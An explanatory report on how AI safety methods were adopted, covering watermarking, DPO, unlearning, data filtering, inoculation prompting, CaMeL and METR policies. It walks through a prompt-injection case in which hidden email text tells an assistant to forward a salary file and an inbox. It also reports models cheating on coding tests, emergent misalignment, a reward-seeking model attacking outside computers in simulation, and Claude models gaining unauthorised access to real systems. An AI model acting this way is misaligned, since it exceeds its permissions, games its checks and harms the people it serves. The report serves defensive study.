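Google uses its own watermark design, SynthID-Text, in Gemini. In simplified form, the software draws two candidate words from the model's probabilities, scores each using a key and the preceding words, and keeps the one with the higher score. If "dull" and "boring" are equally likely, half of the pairs contain one of each, so the word with the higher score is chosen 75% of the time. But each word is equally likely to have the higher score, so neither is favored across many contexts.

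Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports that Google tested the watermark on part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' ratings. Google published the method in *Nature* in 2024 and, according to InfoQ (2026), also open-sourced it.

The Maryland group's influence on these products is doubtful. Anthropic traces this family of watermarks to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, a University of Texas computer scientist then working at OpenAI. Researchers still use the Maryland scheme. For instance, *STAMP Your Content* (2025) applies it to proving that someone trained a model on a particular dataset.

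OpenAI had its own working text watermark by about 2023 but didn't release it. The Columbia Journalism Review notes that in summer 2023 OpenAI and other companies promised the White House to develop ways of marking AI content, such as watermarks. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024), summarising a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that people worldwide favoured detection tools by four to one in an OpenAI survey. But Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reports that almost 30% of ChatGPT's users told the company they would use it less. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, they had been asked what they would do if ChatGPT had watermarks and a rival didn't.

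OpenAI also had more respectable reasons for not releasing the tool. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT*, some employees worried that it would stigmatise people who use ChatGPT because English isn't their first language. Another AI model could also remove the watermark by rewording the text. OpenAI explained in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that it had put images and audio first. It is hard to say how much each reason mattered, but the survey described a real commercial risk.

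Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text in a way that machines can detect. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*. A detailed code of practice is voluntary, but Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies that follow it can presume they comply with the law.

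| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | SynthID-Text | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain |
| In use | By 2024 | New models from August 2026, older ones later | From October 2026 |
| On by default | In Gemini | Worldwide | In ChatGPT and Codex in the EU |
| Stated reason | – | The AI Act | The AI Act |

OpenAI's rollout is good evidence that the law mattered, because the company has the same watermarking technology everywhere but turns it on by default only where the law requires it. Elsewhere, business customers can choose to add the watermark to text from OpenAI's API. Anthropic watermarks text worldwide, but partly because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. Google's earlier adoption shows that a company may also add watermarks voluntarily if it expects to lose little.

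A law that applies to every company also removes most of the risk found in OpenAI's survey, since customers in the EU can't easily move to a large rival that doesn't use watermarks. Customers could still run an open model on their own computers and switch the watermark off. A European Commission (2026) study found that marking methods need little computation and don't significantly reduce the quality of the text.

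The protection is also limited. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false alarm rate of 1%. It did substantially worse on mathematics, which allows less choice of words.

Outsiders can't easily check that companies have complied, either. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key. A published test found nothing in ten attempts on a model that Anthropic describes as watermarked. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern, but the model refused 44% of the requests and the result was officially inconclusive. OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, so for now most people have to rely on the companies'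 claims.

### Direct preference optimisation

Companies adopted direct preference optimisation (DPO) much faster than any of these methods, and no law required them to. It is used in the last stage of training, when a language model learns to give answers that people prefer. The usual method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared pairs of answers, developers trained a second model to predict those choices, and the language model then wrote new answers and learned from the second model's scores. The last step was unstable and needed careful tuning.

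Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford found a way to skip the second model and the reinforcement learning, which they described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Let $r(x,y)$ be the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi_0$ give the original model's probabilities. The best model that the old method could produce is

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

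where $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But rearranging the equation gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

People's choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Developers can therefore train the model directly on the human comparisons by minimising

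$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer people preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Training makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the original model, and the rejected one less likely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with making training much less complex and more stable.

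The AI company Hugging Face released Zephyr-7B, a small open model trained with DPO, within five months of the paper. Meta used DPO for Llama 3 in April 2024, and OpenAI offered it to customers for adapting its models that December. Many developers have since returned to reinforcement learning for tasks such as mathematics, where software can check the answer. DPO remains a common stage in training open models, but the frontier developers publish too little about their methods for outsiders to tell how much they use it.

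DPO and adversarial training both came from universities, with working code and a clear mathematical argument, and both changed how companies train models. But DPO used data that companies already had and saved them work, while adversarial training took about eight times the computation and made models worse at their ordinary tasks. The comparison is imperfect because DPO is not specifically a safety method. A company can use it to make a model more honest or just more flattering, depending on which answers people prefer.

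### The WMDP test and unlearning

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a safety test and a safety method together, so their adoption can be compared. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Developing them with the data company Scale AI and academic experts cost more than $200,000. The questions cover knowledge related to weapons and attacks, but the team removed anything that experts considered too sensitive to publish.

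The accompanying method, unlearning, tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. A model that merely refuses to answer still has the knowledge, and a clever prompt may get it out. Li and colleagues trained the model on two goals at once,

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}.$$

The first term pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous texts towards that of a novice. The second keeps its activity on ordinary Wikipedia text close to the original, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Random guessing would score 25% in each column below.

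| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after unlearning | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after unlearning | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

The models lost little general knowledge on average, but they lost a lot in neighbouring subjects, including much of the introductory virology and computer security that students and defenders need. Li and colleagues suggested giving approved professionals the original model.

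The method's developers also tested whether an automated attack could recover the supposedly removed knowledge, but they used only one biology question and one cybersecurity question. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) later found that much of the knowledge could still be recovered. As with the defences of 2018, the developers' own tests had made the method look stronger than it was.

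Researchers adopted the test widely. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, still uses a later version with 3,668 questions. At least one frontier developer, xAI, has also used the test, publishing WMDP scores for Grok 4 in 2025. Its decision was not quite independent, because the Center for AI Safety's director, Dan Hendrycks, also advises xAI. No frontier developer appears to have announced that it uses the unlearning method in a released model, though some have tried filtering hazardous material out of the training data instead.

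This difference is easy to understand because a developer can run the test in a few hours without changing its product, whereas unlearning makes the product worse at virology and may not stop a determined attacker. Li and colleagues also caution that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, so a company can publish a high score without having to act on it.

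## Outside methods at frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Attackers have often managed to recover the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove. If a model is never trained on the dangerous material, attackers should have much less to recover. At least one frontier developer was filtering its training data for this reason by 2024. Frontier developers have published little about how well filtering works, though, and outsiders have published much more.

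### Training without the dangerous documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Some learned from ordinary data and others from data without documents about dangerous biology. The team came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Their filter has two stages:

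1. Software looks for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". A document with fewer than two of them goes straight into the training data.
2. A small language model, which the team trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and rejects those it rates as hazardous.

Out of a million documents, about 916,000 pass the first stage, so the slower second stage has to read only 84,000. It needed 0.83% as much computation as training the main model. A frontier developer's share should be even smaller. Training a model with $N$ parameters takes roughly $6N$ operations per token, while the filter takes some number $f$ whatever the model's size, so the filter's share is about

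$$\frac{f}{6N}.$$

With ten times as many parameters, 0.83% falls to about 0.08%.

The text lost to filtering may matter more than the computation that filtering requires. For most of the training, the team skipped the second stage and discarded every document the list caught, about 8% of the total. Where they used the second stage, it cleared nearly half of the documents the list had caught.

The team measured dangerous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, but first had to fix the test, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. On a harder version, in which the model can't compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge didn't noticeably decline. But the team left virology and medical genetics out of the general tests because they overlapped with the knowledge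 being filtered out, so the results don't show whether filtering avoids damaging the related subjects that unlearning had damaged.

Filtering's main advantage is that it is hard to undo. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and a few hundred steps usually defeat safeguards added to a finished model. In the team's tests, the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of training on biology papers, more than ten times as much as the best alternatives. Even harmless training on Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous topics, but it didn't bring back the filtered knowledge.

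Ten thousand steps is still not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think attackers may find good training material harder to get than computing power.

Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing facts. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and an AI system with web search could find such a passage for itself. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses withstood both further training and a supplied passage. A company that keeps its model private could make use of this weakness by giving approved scientists access to a database of the missing material.

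The method probably works better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to attack, perhaps because a model has to recognise toxic text to refuse to write it.

### Whether the developers got the idea from outsiders

The dates give *Deep Ignorance* little credit for the developers' decision to filter.

| Date | Event |
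|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI's report on GPT-4o lists information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the material it filtered from the training data |
| August 5, 2025 | OpenAI releases its gpt-oss open models and says it reused GPT-4o's filters for them |
| Later that week | *Deep Ignorance* appears |
| August 19, 2025 | Anthropic publishes its own filtering experiments |

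OpenAI was filtering about a year before *Deep Ignorance* appeared. Anthropic published less than two weeks later, which is too little time to plan the experiments, train the models and write up the results. The UK AI Security Institute tests models for frontier developers, so its staff may have discussed the idea with them earlier, but there is no public evidence that such conversations changed anything. O'Brien and colleagues describe the companies' work as concurrent with theirs.

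*Deep Ignorance* supplied evidence that the companies had not. It notes that none of the developers gave precise details of what it had filtered, how much, or how it judged the result. Anthropic's experiments later provided some of this information. Filtering removed about a third of its model's advantage over random guessing on questions about weapons. This was a much weaker effect than in *Deep Ignorance*, though the tests and filters were different.

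OpenAI therefore made filtering the default for at least GPT-4o and gpt-oss. The level of adoption in Anthropic's released models is unknown. The usual source is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model. In its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", and it uses nearly the same words for Sonnet 5.5. "Classification" could mean filtering out weapons knowledge or spam. In *System Card*, Willison commented on the "expected vague description of the training data" in an earlier Anthropic card.

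Anthropic also gave Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as a larger model, and treated it as having dangerous capabilities in that area. Anthropic may still have filtered out some of the relevant knowledge and added the protections as a precaution. Companies choose what to report in system cards, so a method's absence from one is poor evidence that the company doesn't use it.

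### Asking for bad behaviour during training

Filtering removes whole documents, but sometimes a single example teaches both something useful and something harmful. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on them learns both habits. To teach it only the capitals, the team added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example. When they removed the instruction, the model answered in English and still often used capitals.

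The likely reason is that training changes a model most when an example surprises it. Suppose a model can answer only in English or Spanish, and $p$ is the probability that it chooses Spanish. In the standard kind of training, each Spanish example pushes the score for Spanish upwards in proportion to

$$1 - p.$$

To use invented numbers, $p$ might be 0.01 and the push 0.99 without the instruction. With the instruction, $p$ might be 0.95 and the push 0.05, about 20 times weaker. The model can already follow the instruction, so training does little to make it speak Spanish in general.

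This can also limit much worse habits. Earlier research had found that training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The training apparently teaches the model that it is malicious. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When they removed the instruction after training, the model rarely gave malicious answers, though it still wrote insecure code. A similar instruction that didn't mention insecure code didn't have this effect, so the result depended on what the instruction said.

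A second team studied a problem closer to the developers' own work. AI companies often reward a model when its code passes a test, and the model may learn to cheat by writing code that passes only that test. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model entirely on such cheating solutions, with instructions that asked for code that would fail on all other inputs. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before the training. It had apparently learned how to write code from these examples without learning to cheat by default.

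The method is sensitive to wording. In another experiment by the team, a model learned to agree with users who were wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this habit, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well. The team suggest picking the instruction that best produces the bad behaviour before training. In four of their five tests, this way of choosing predicted success moderately or well, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. It failed completely on a model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions.

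Inoculation can also hide a problem instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained with the "malicious, evil" instruction misbehaved again under various prompts, including a harmless one. Researchers then replaced the instruction with an invented word, hoping that nothing in ordinary use would resemble it. But *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that phrases such as "quarantine mode" still brought back some of the bad behaviour. A company that tested only with ordinary prompts could easily miss such behaviour.

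Outsiders deserve much of the credit for the method. Tan's team came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit, University College London, McGill University and the UK AI Security Institute. Two senior members of Wichers's team worked at Anthropic, and others were on Anthropic's fellowship programme, on an independent training programme or at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The two teams worked at the same time.

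Anthropic has also adopted the method, stating in November 2025, when it published research on how cheating in training can lead to wider misbehaviour, that it was using inoculation prompting to train its production Claude models. The extent of that use is harder to establish. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a version of Claude on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, and in simulations it attacked other organisations' computers to get a better score. One of these Anthropic researchers recommended that labs combine better monitoring with "general techniques like inoculation prompting". The recommendation fits Anthropic's earlier statement but doesn't show which current models the company trains this way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at about the same time, describes many measures against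 cheating in training but doesn't mention inoculation.

Both teams' 2025 experiments used only training on fixed examples, but much of the cheating that worries developers arises in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own attempts. Tan and colleagues cite a separate study in which similar instructions helped reduce cheating in reinforcement learning too.

### Prompt injection and the two-model design

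An attacker can put instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its user's request and the email as one stream of text and can't reliably tell which part to obey.

Suppose Anna tells her AI assistant, "Send Ben the file he asks for in his latest email." Ben is a contractor who wants to see the company's salaries. In the email he asks for a meeting agenda, but he adds, in white text on a white background, that the file is called `salaries.xlsx` and that the assistant should also forward him Anna's whole inbox. An unprotected assistant might send him both the salary file and the inbox.

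Simon Willison, an independent programmer who had given prompt injection its name, proposed a defence on his blog in April 2023. It divides the work between two models:

1. A privileged model reads Anna's request but never sees the email. It decides to fetch Ben's latest email, find out which file he wants and send it to him.
2. Ordinary software fetches the email and passes it to a quarantined model, which can't use any tools.
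3. The quarantined model works out the file name. The software stores the name under a label, such as `$FILE`, so that the privileged model never reads Ben's words.
4. The privileged model tells the software to send `$FILE` to Ben.

Ben can't get the inbox this way, because the model that reads his email can't forward anything. But he can still get the salaries, because his hidden text can make the quarantined model return the wrong file name, which changes the data in the plan without changing the plan itself.

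In 2025 researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, which builds on Willison's design and names it as a source. CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program before anyone opens the email. In simplified form:

```python
email = get_latest_email(sender="Ben")
name = quarantined_model("Which file does he want?", email)
file = find_file(name)
send_email(to="Ben", attachment=file)
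```

Separate software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from and who may see it. Let $R(v)$ be the set of people allowed to see a value $v$. If the program combines two values $u$ and $w$, the result gets the set

$$R(u) \cap R(w).$$

The software sends $v$ only if every recipient belongs to $R(v)$. If only Anna and the finance department may read `salaries.xlsx`, the software does not send it to Ben and can ask Anna what to do. The rule resembles Bell and LaPadula's ban on copying secrets into unclassified files. CaMeL also calls its records "capabilities", after the protected tokens in PSOS and similar systems.

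The guarantee has limits. Ben could still trick the assistant into sending another file that he is allowed to read, or into giving Anna a false summary of his email. Someone also has to write the rules for every tool. If Anna gets too many permission requests, she may start approving them without reading them.

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of realistic tasks involving email, banking, travel and office work. The revised version of their paper reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. It therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks, and it typically processed nearly three times as much text.

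### Prompt injection defences in products

Google has adopted part of the idea. In December 2025 it announced protections for an AI agent in its Chrome browser, including a second model that checks each action the agent proposes and can veto it. The second model receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page can't directly mislead it. Google wrote that the two-model design and CaMeL partly inspired this check.

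That is unusually clear evidence of influence on a product, but Chrome's design gives a weaker guarantee than CaMeL. Chrome's planning model still reads web pages, so an attacker can influence the plan and then try to get a harmful action past the checker. CaMeL's fixed plan would suit a browser agent poorly, because the agent often has to read one page before it can decide where to go next. Google also employed most of CaMeL's developers, so only Willison and the ETH Zurich researchers were outsiders.

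In its system cards, Anthropic measures how well its models resist prompt injection. In May 2026, it reported that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust to these attacks than Opus 4.7, but that additional safeguards closed the gap in practice. It also paid outsiders to look for successful attacks during a one-week live test. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 performed about as well overall as Opus 4.8 and another recent model. These reports don't establish whether Anthropic's products also separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, as Willison proposed.

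A low attack rate protects less than it may seem to. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and an attacker can make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

CaMeL instead blocks a forbidden action however many times Ben tries, provided that the rules are right and the software has no bugs.

### METR's thresholds and twelve company policies

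Outsiders have had more success with a written policy than with most technical methods. In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed that companies decide in advance which dangerous capabilities would require stronger protection. METR began as a team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center.

A policy of this kind names a capability, requires the company to test for it, and states what must happen if a model has it. For example, Anthropic's policy in 2025 had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. If a model might cross it, Anthropic had to protect the model better against theft and misuse.

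Anthropic adopted the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023 and thanked METR's team for originating the framework that inspired it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 12 had done so by December 2025 and counted how many of their policies contained each common element.

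| Element | Policies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use the model | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 9 |
| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

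Three of the 12 policies lack thresholds, METR's central idea. Companies more often promised steps they could take while still building and selling models, such as adding safeguards, than steps that might force them to stop.

The policies spread faster than CaMeL because they don't make a model slower or less capable unless it crosses a threshold, and because a company can write its own. Publishing one also helped companies show governments that they were acting responsibly. Laws have since made such policies harder to abandon. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI asks signatories to define risk levels by what a model can do. METR's influence on Anthropic is well documented, but the later companies were also responding to Anthropic's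 example and to governments.

### What happens in practice

A published policy shows what a company has promised, but not whether its staff have the time, tools and authority to do it. Anthropic's disclosures about its own failures show how far practice can fall short of policy. In July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Another organisation had set up the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet.

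The following month, Anthropic described wider problems. It had accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which it tries hard to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its plans. Its engineers were also creating training tasks faster than its systems could check them. In April the company had stopped changes to these tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them during that time. It had also monitored its tests of new models too little, and for most tests had checked only a sample of the records afterwards. Anthropic later acknowledged that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

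Redwood Research thought that the accidental training was easy to prevent. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the writer suggests that checking 100 random samples would probably have exposed the fault, which affected 8% of training tasks. If each sample had an 8% chance of showing it, the chance of missing it in all 100 would be

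$$0.92^{100} \approx 0.02\%.$$

The writer admits to speculating about what went wrong inside Anthropic, and the calculation assumes that the person checking would recognise the fault. But the calculation suggests that making somebody responsible for using a method was harder than finding one.

Companies can also do more than their policies require. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the model described in its *System Card* (2026), only to selected partners. According to *Overview*, a summary of the card, the company restricted access because the model was so good at breaking into software, not because its safety policy required it to. By then Anthropic had also moved from version 2.2 of the policy, which METR had examined four months earlier, to version 3.0, as *claude mythos preview* notes. A company can change a promise that has become inconvenient unless a law or contract fixes the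 terms.

None of this shows that Anthropic is worse than its competitors, because a company that discloses its mistakes gives critics more evidence than one that doesn't.

### Invention or integration

Anthropic's account is relevant to a disagreement about where AI security most needs help. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) argues that researchers get more credit for breaking AI systems than for protecting them. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of the field and found 644 about attacks and 518 about defences. In 15 other surveys, the average ratio of attack papers to defence papers was about two to one.

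Zhang's explanation is that the two kinds of research face different standards. An attack has to work only once, perhaps in favourable conditions, whereas a defence has to withstand many attacks on many models without making the models slow or inaccurate. The count is only weak evidence for spending more on defence. Attack papers may be more numerous because they take less work to produce, and citations in reviews aren't a representative sample of the field.

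Zhang also sets out the serious objection that there are already enough ideas for defences, but they are hard to fit into real products, slow those products down, or require changes to equipment and working habits. On this view, more papers wouldn't help much, and the money would do more good spent on engineering and maintenance. Zhang accepts that this may be true in some areas, but replies that if companies develop defences privately, nobody else can learn which ones work.

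Anthropic's problems with training tasks support the objection. Its automated monitors had flagged some of the faulty tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use. Reviewers might have trusted a better detector more, but the company already had a warning and didn't act on it. CaMeL also partly supports the objection, since it has a working prototype and a strong guarantee but requires companies to rebuild their assistants around it.

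Other evidence shows that the field still lacks good defences to integrate. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar tricks. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of their developers had reported almost no successful attacks. A company that had spent a year building one of those defences into its product would have made a mistake.

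The more pressing problem therefore depends on the method. Inoculation prompting takes one extra sentence in the training data, so it is easy to integrate, and researchers mainly need to find out when the bad behaviour comes back. For CaMeL, the harder work is writing rules that fit thousands of tools and that users will tolerate. Data filtering comes closest to the situation that worries Zhang. OpenAI integrated it into its training by 2024 but has published too little for outsiders to tell how much dangerous knowledge its filters remove.

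## Scientist AI and other safer-by-design AI projects now under way

Data filtering, inoculation prompting and CaMeL all keep the two usual stages of training a language model, which first learns to continue human text and then to give answers that earn a reward. Yoshua Bengio thinks both stages are dangerous, because imitating people may teach a model human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding it for results may teach it to pursue things nobody asked for. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025, is trying to build Scientist AI, a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true.

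### From text to probabilities

Suppose the training data include a web page where a shop says a herb cures migraine. An ordinary language model learns to write similar sentences, whereas Scientist AI would try to explain why the page exists.

1. Software rewrites the text as a statement that is certainly true: "On 3 May a shop's website said that the herb cures migraine." Most text gets this form, which LawZero calls a communication act. A much smaller set of statements, such as checked proofs, the outputs of computer programs and direct measurements, gets a different form reserved for facts.
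2. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that would account for the page, such as "the shop sells the herb". It must always include the claim itself, "the herb cures migraine", in the factual form.
3. A neural network, the Predictor, estimates the probability of each statement. Training favours explanations that fit the data and each other.
4. Training uses a fixed set of past data. Nothing that happens because of the Predictor's answers can affect its score.
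5. People can then use the factual form to ask whether the herb works, instead of asking what somebody would say about it.

Training aims for the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach from its starting beliefs and the data. Suppose this reasoner initially gives the herb a 10% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 9. If shops are 1.5 times as likely to make the claim when a herb works than when it doesn't, the odds rise only to 1 to 6, or 14%. Other shops that merely copied the claim add no evidence. A medical trial whose result is 16 times as likely if the herb works raises the odds to 16 to 6, or 73%.

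Nearly all the confirmed facts would come from mathematics, programming and science. The Predictor has to learn from them what the factual form means, then apply it to subjects such as psychology and politics. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that if this failed, the system would give uncertain answers rather than confident falsehoods. Those answers would be honest, but a system that answered "about 50%" to most questions about people would be useless as a guardrail.

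LawZero uses step 4 to address an old problem with AI "oracles", systems that only answer questions. An oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts could improve its score by making the world easier to predict. Bengio's extreme example is an oracle that gets people to kill each other. Scientist AI should not have this incentive because its score depends on data that it can't change. LawZero calls this property consequence invariance.

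### A guardrail first, an agent later

LawZero's first intended use for the Predictor is to check the actions of other AI systems. Let $H$ be a harm that the designers describe in ordinary language, and let $Q$ be the Predictor's probability. The guardrail allows an action $a$ only if

$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H\mid a) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H\mid \text{no action}) < \alpha,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If an action would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the difference is 2.3, so a threshold of $\alpha = 1$ would block it. A rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 also gives 2.3, so the threshold has to depend on how bad the harm is. Bengio thinks society should make that choice.

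LawZero wants to eventually turn the Predictor into an agent by asking it which action is most likely to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. If developers trained the agent separately from the guardrail, it might learn to find actions that the guardrail misjudges. Bengio therefore proposes training one network as both agent and guardrail, and keeping the agent away from actions whose risk the guardrail can't estimate well. This part of the plan has less support because the published theorem covers only the Predictor.

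### The theorem and its assumptions

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a chosen amount compared with a Predictor that never answers.

They sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training error. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. At any point in training,

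$$P(\text{dangerous}) = \sum_b P(b)\,P(\text{dangerous}\mid b) \le \sum_b P(b)\,CR = CR.$$

If $R$ were one in a trillion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion.

The proof is only a few lines long, so the result is as good as its assumptions:

- $R$ is tiny. Serious harm would take many wrong safety judgements that fit together, and very few networks would make exactly those mistakes.
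- $C$ is modest. Training gets no information about consequences, so it has no direct reason to favour dangerous networks over others with the same error.
- The perfect reasoner would be safe behind the guardrail. It needs enough data to recognise the hazards, and small permitted risks must not add up to a large one. If 1,000 answers each added 0.005 to the log-odds, the total of 5 would multiply the odds of harm by about 148.
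- Nobody has rigged the data or the starting beliefs.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate $R$ with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The guardrail might have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users to cause severe harm. If 1% of networks made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$.

But a neural network's mistakes are rarely independent. A network that wrongly treats flattery as harmless could make all 10,000 mistakes at once. If 1% of the networks in some band had a flaw like that, $R$ would be at least 1%. With $C = 1{,}000$, the limit would then be at least 10, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Bengio and colleagues say the theorem doesn't need independence. They also expect broad errors to put a network in a different band, usually one with a higher training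 error. That might make such networks rare by the end of training, but it wouldn't lower the limit in the theorem as stated, because $R$ is the highest share in any band.

They acknowledge that nobody can directly compute $R$ or $C$ in practice. They propose searching narrow bands for dangerous Predictors, which could refute the claim that $R$ is small if it found many, but couldn't prove the claim if it found none. Readers who distrust the assumption about $C$ can rely on a simpler result, that with enough computation the Predictor approaches the perfect reasoner and becomes as safe as that reasoner. But this result guarantees nothing about a network that is still some way from the perfect reasoner, as any real network will be.

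The safety case also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, agents built on the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. It doesn't rule out beliefs inside the network that the Explainer can't express in words. It lists requirements for the software that rewrites the training text but doesn't provide a finished algorithm.

### Two demonstrations and no published results

LawZero plans two kinds of experiment. In one, it would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare each with an open model of the same size trained on the same data in the ordinary way. This would be a fairly clean test of whether the new training makes a model more honest and how much it reduces its capability, but it wouldn't show that the method works at the size of a commercial model.

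The other experiment would take a larger existing model, preferably one that hasn't yet gone through reinforcement learning, and continue its training with Scientist AI's objective and data. LawZero would measure deception during this training, hoping to see it fall steadily. The result would be closer to something a company could use, but it would lack the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch.

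Measuring capability has proved awkward. Bengio said that a little further training on any data lowers most open models' benchmark scores, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to the tests. A sensible control would be to give a second copy of the model the same amount of ordinary training. If that copy fell from 70% to 64% and the Scientist AI version fell from 70% to 63%, the new method would account for only one point of the seven-point drop.

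LawZero doesn't appear to have published results from either experiment. The one experimental paper on LawZero's research page instead tests whether existing models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when someone disturbs their internal activity, and reports that they often could. The safety paper leaves testing of its main assumptions to future work.

### What the money can buy

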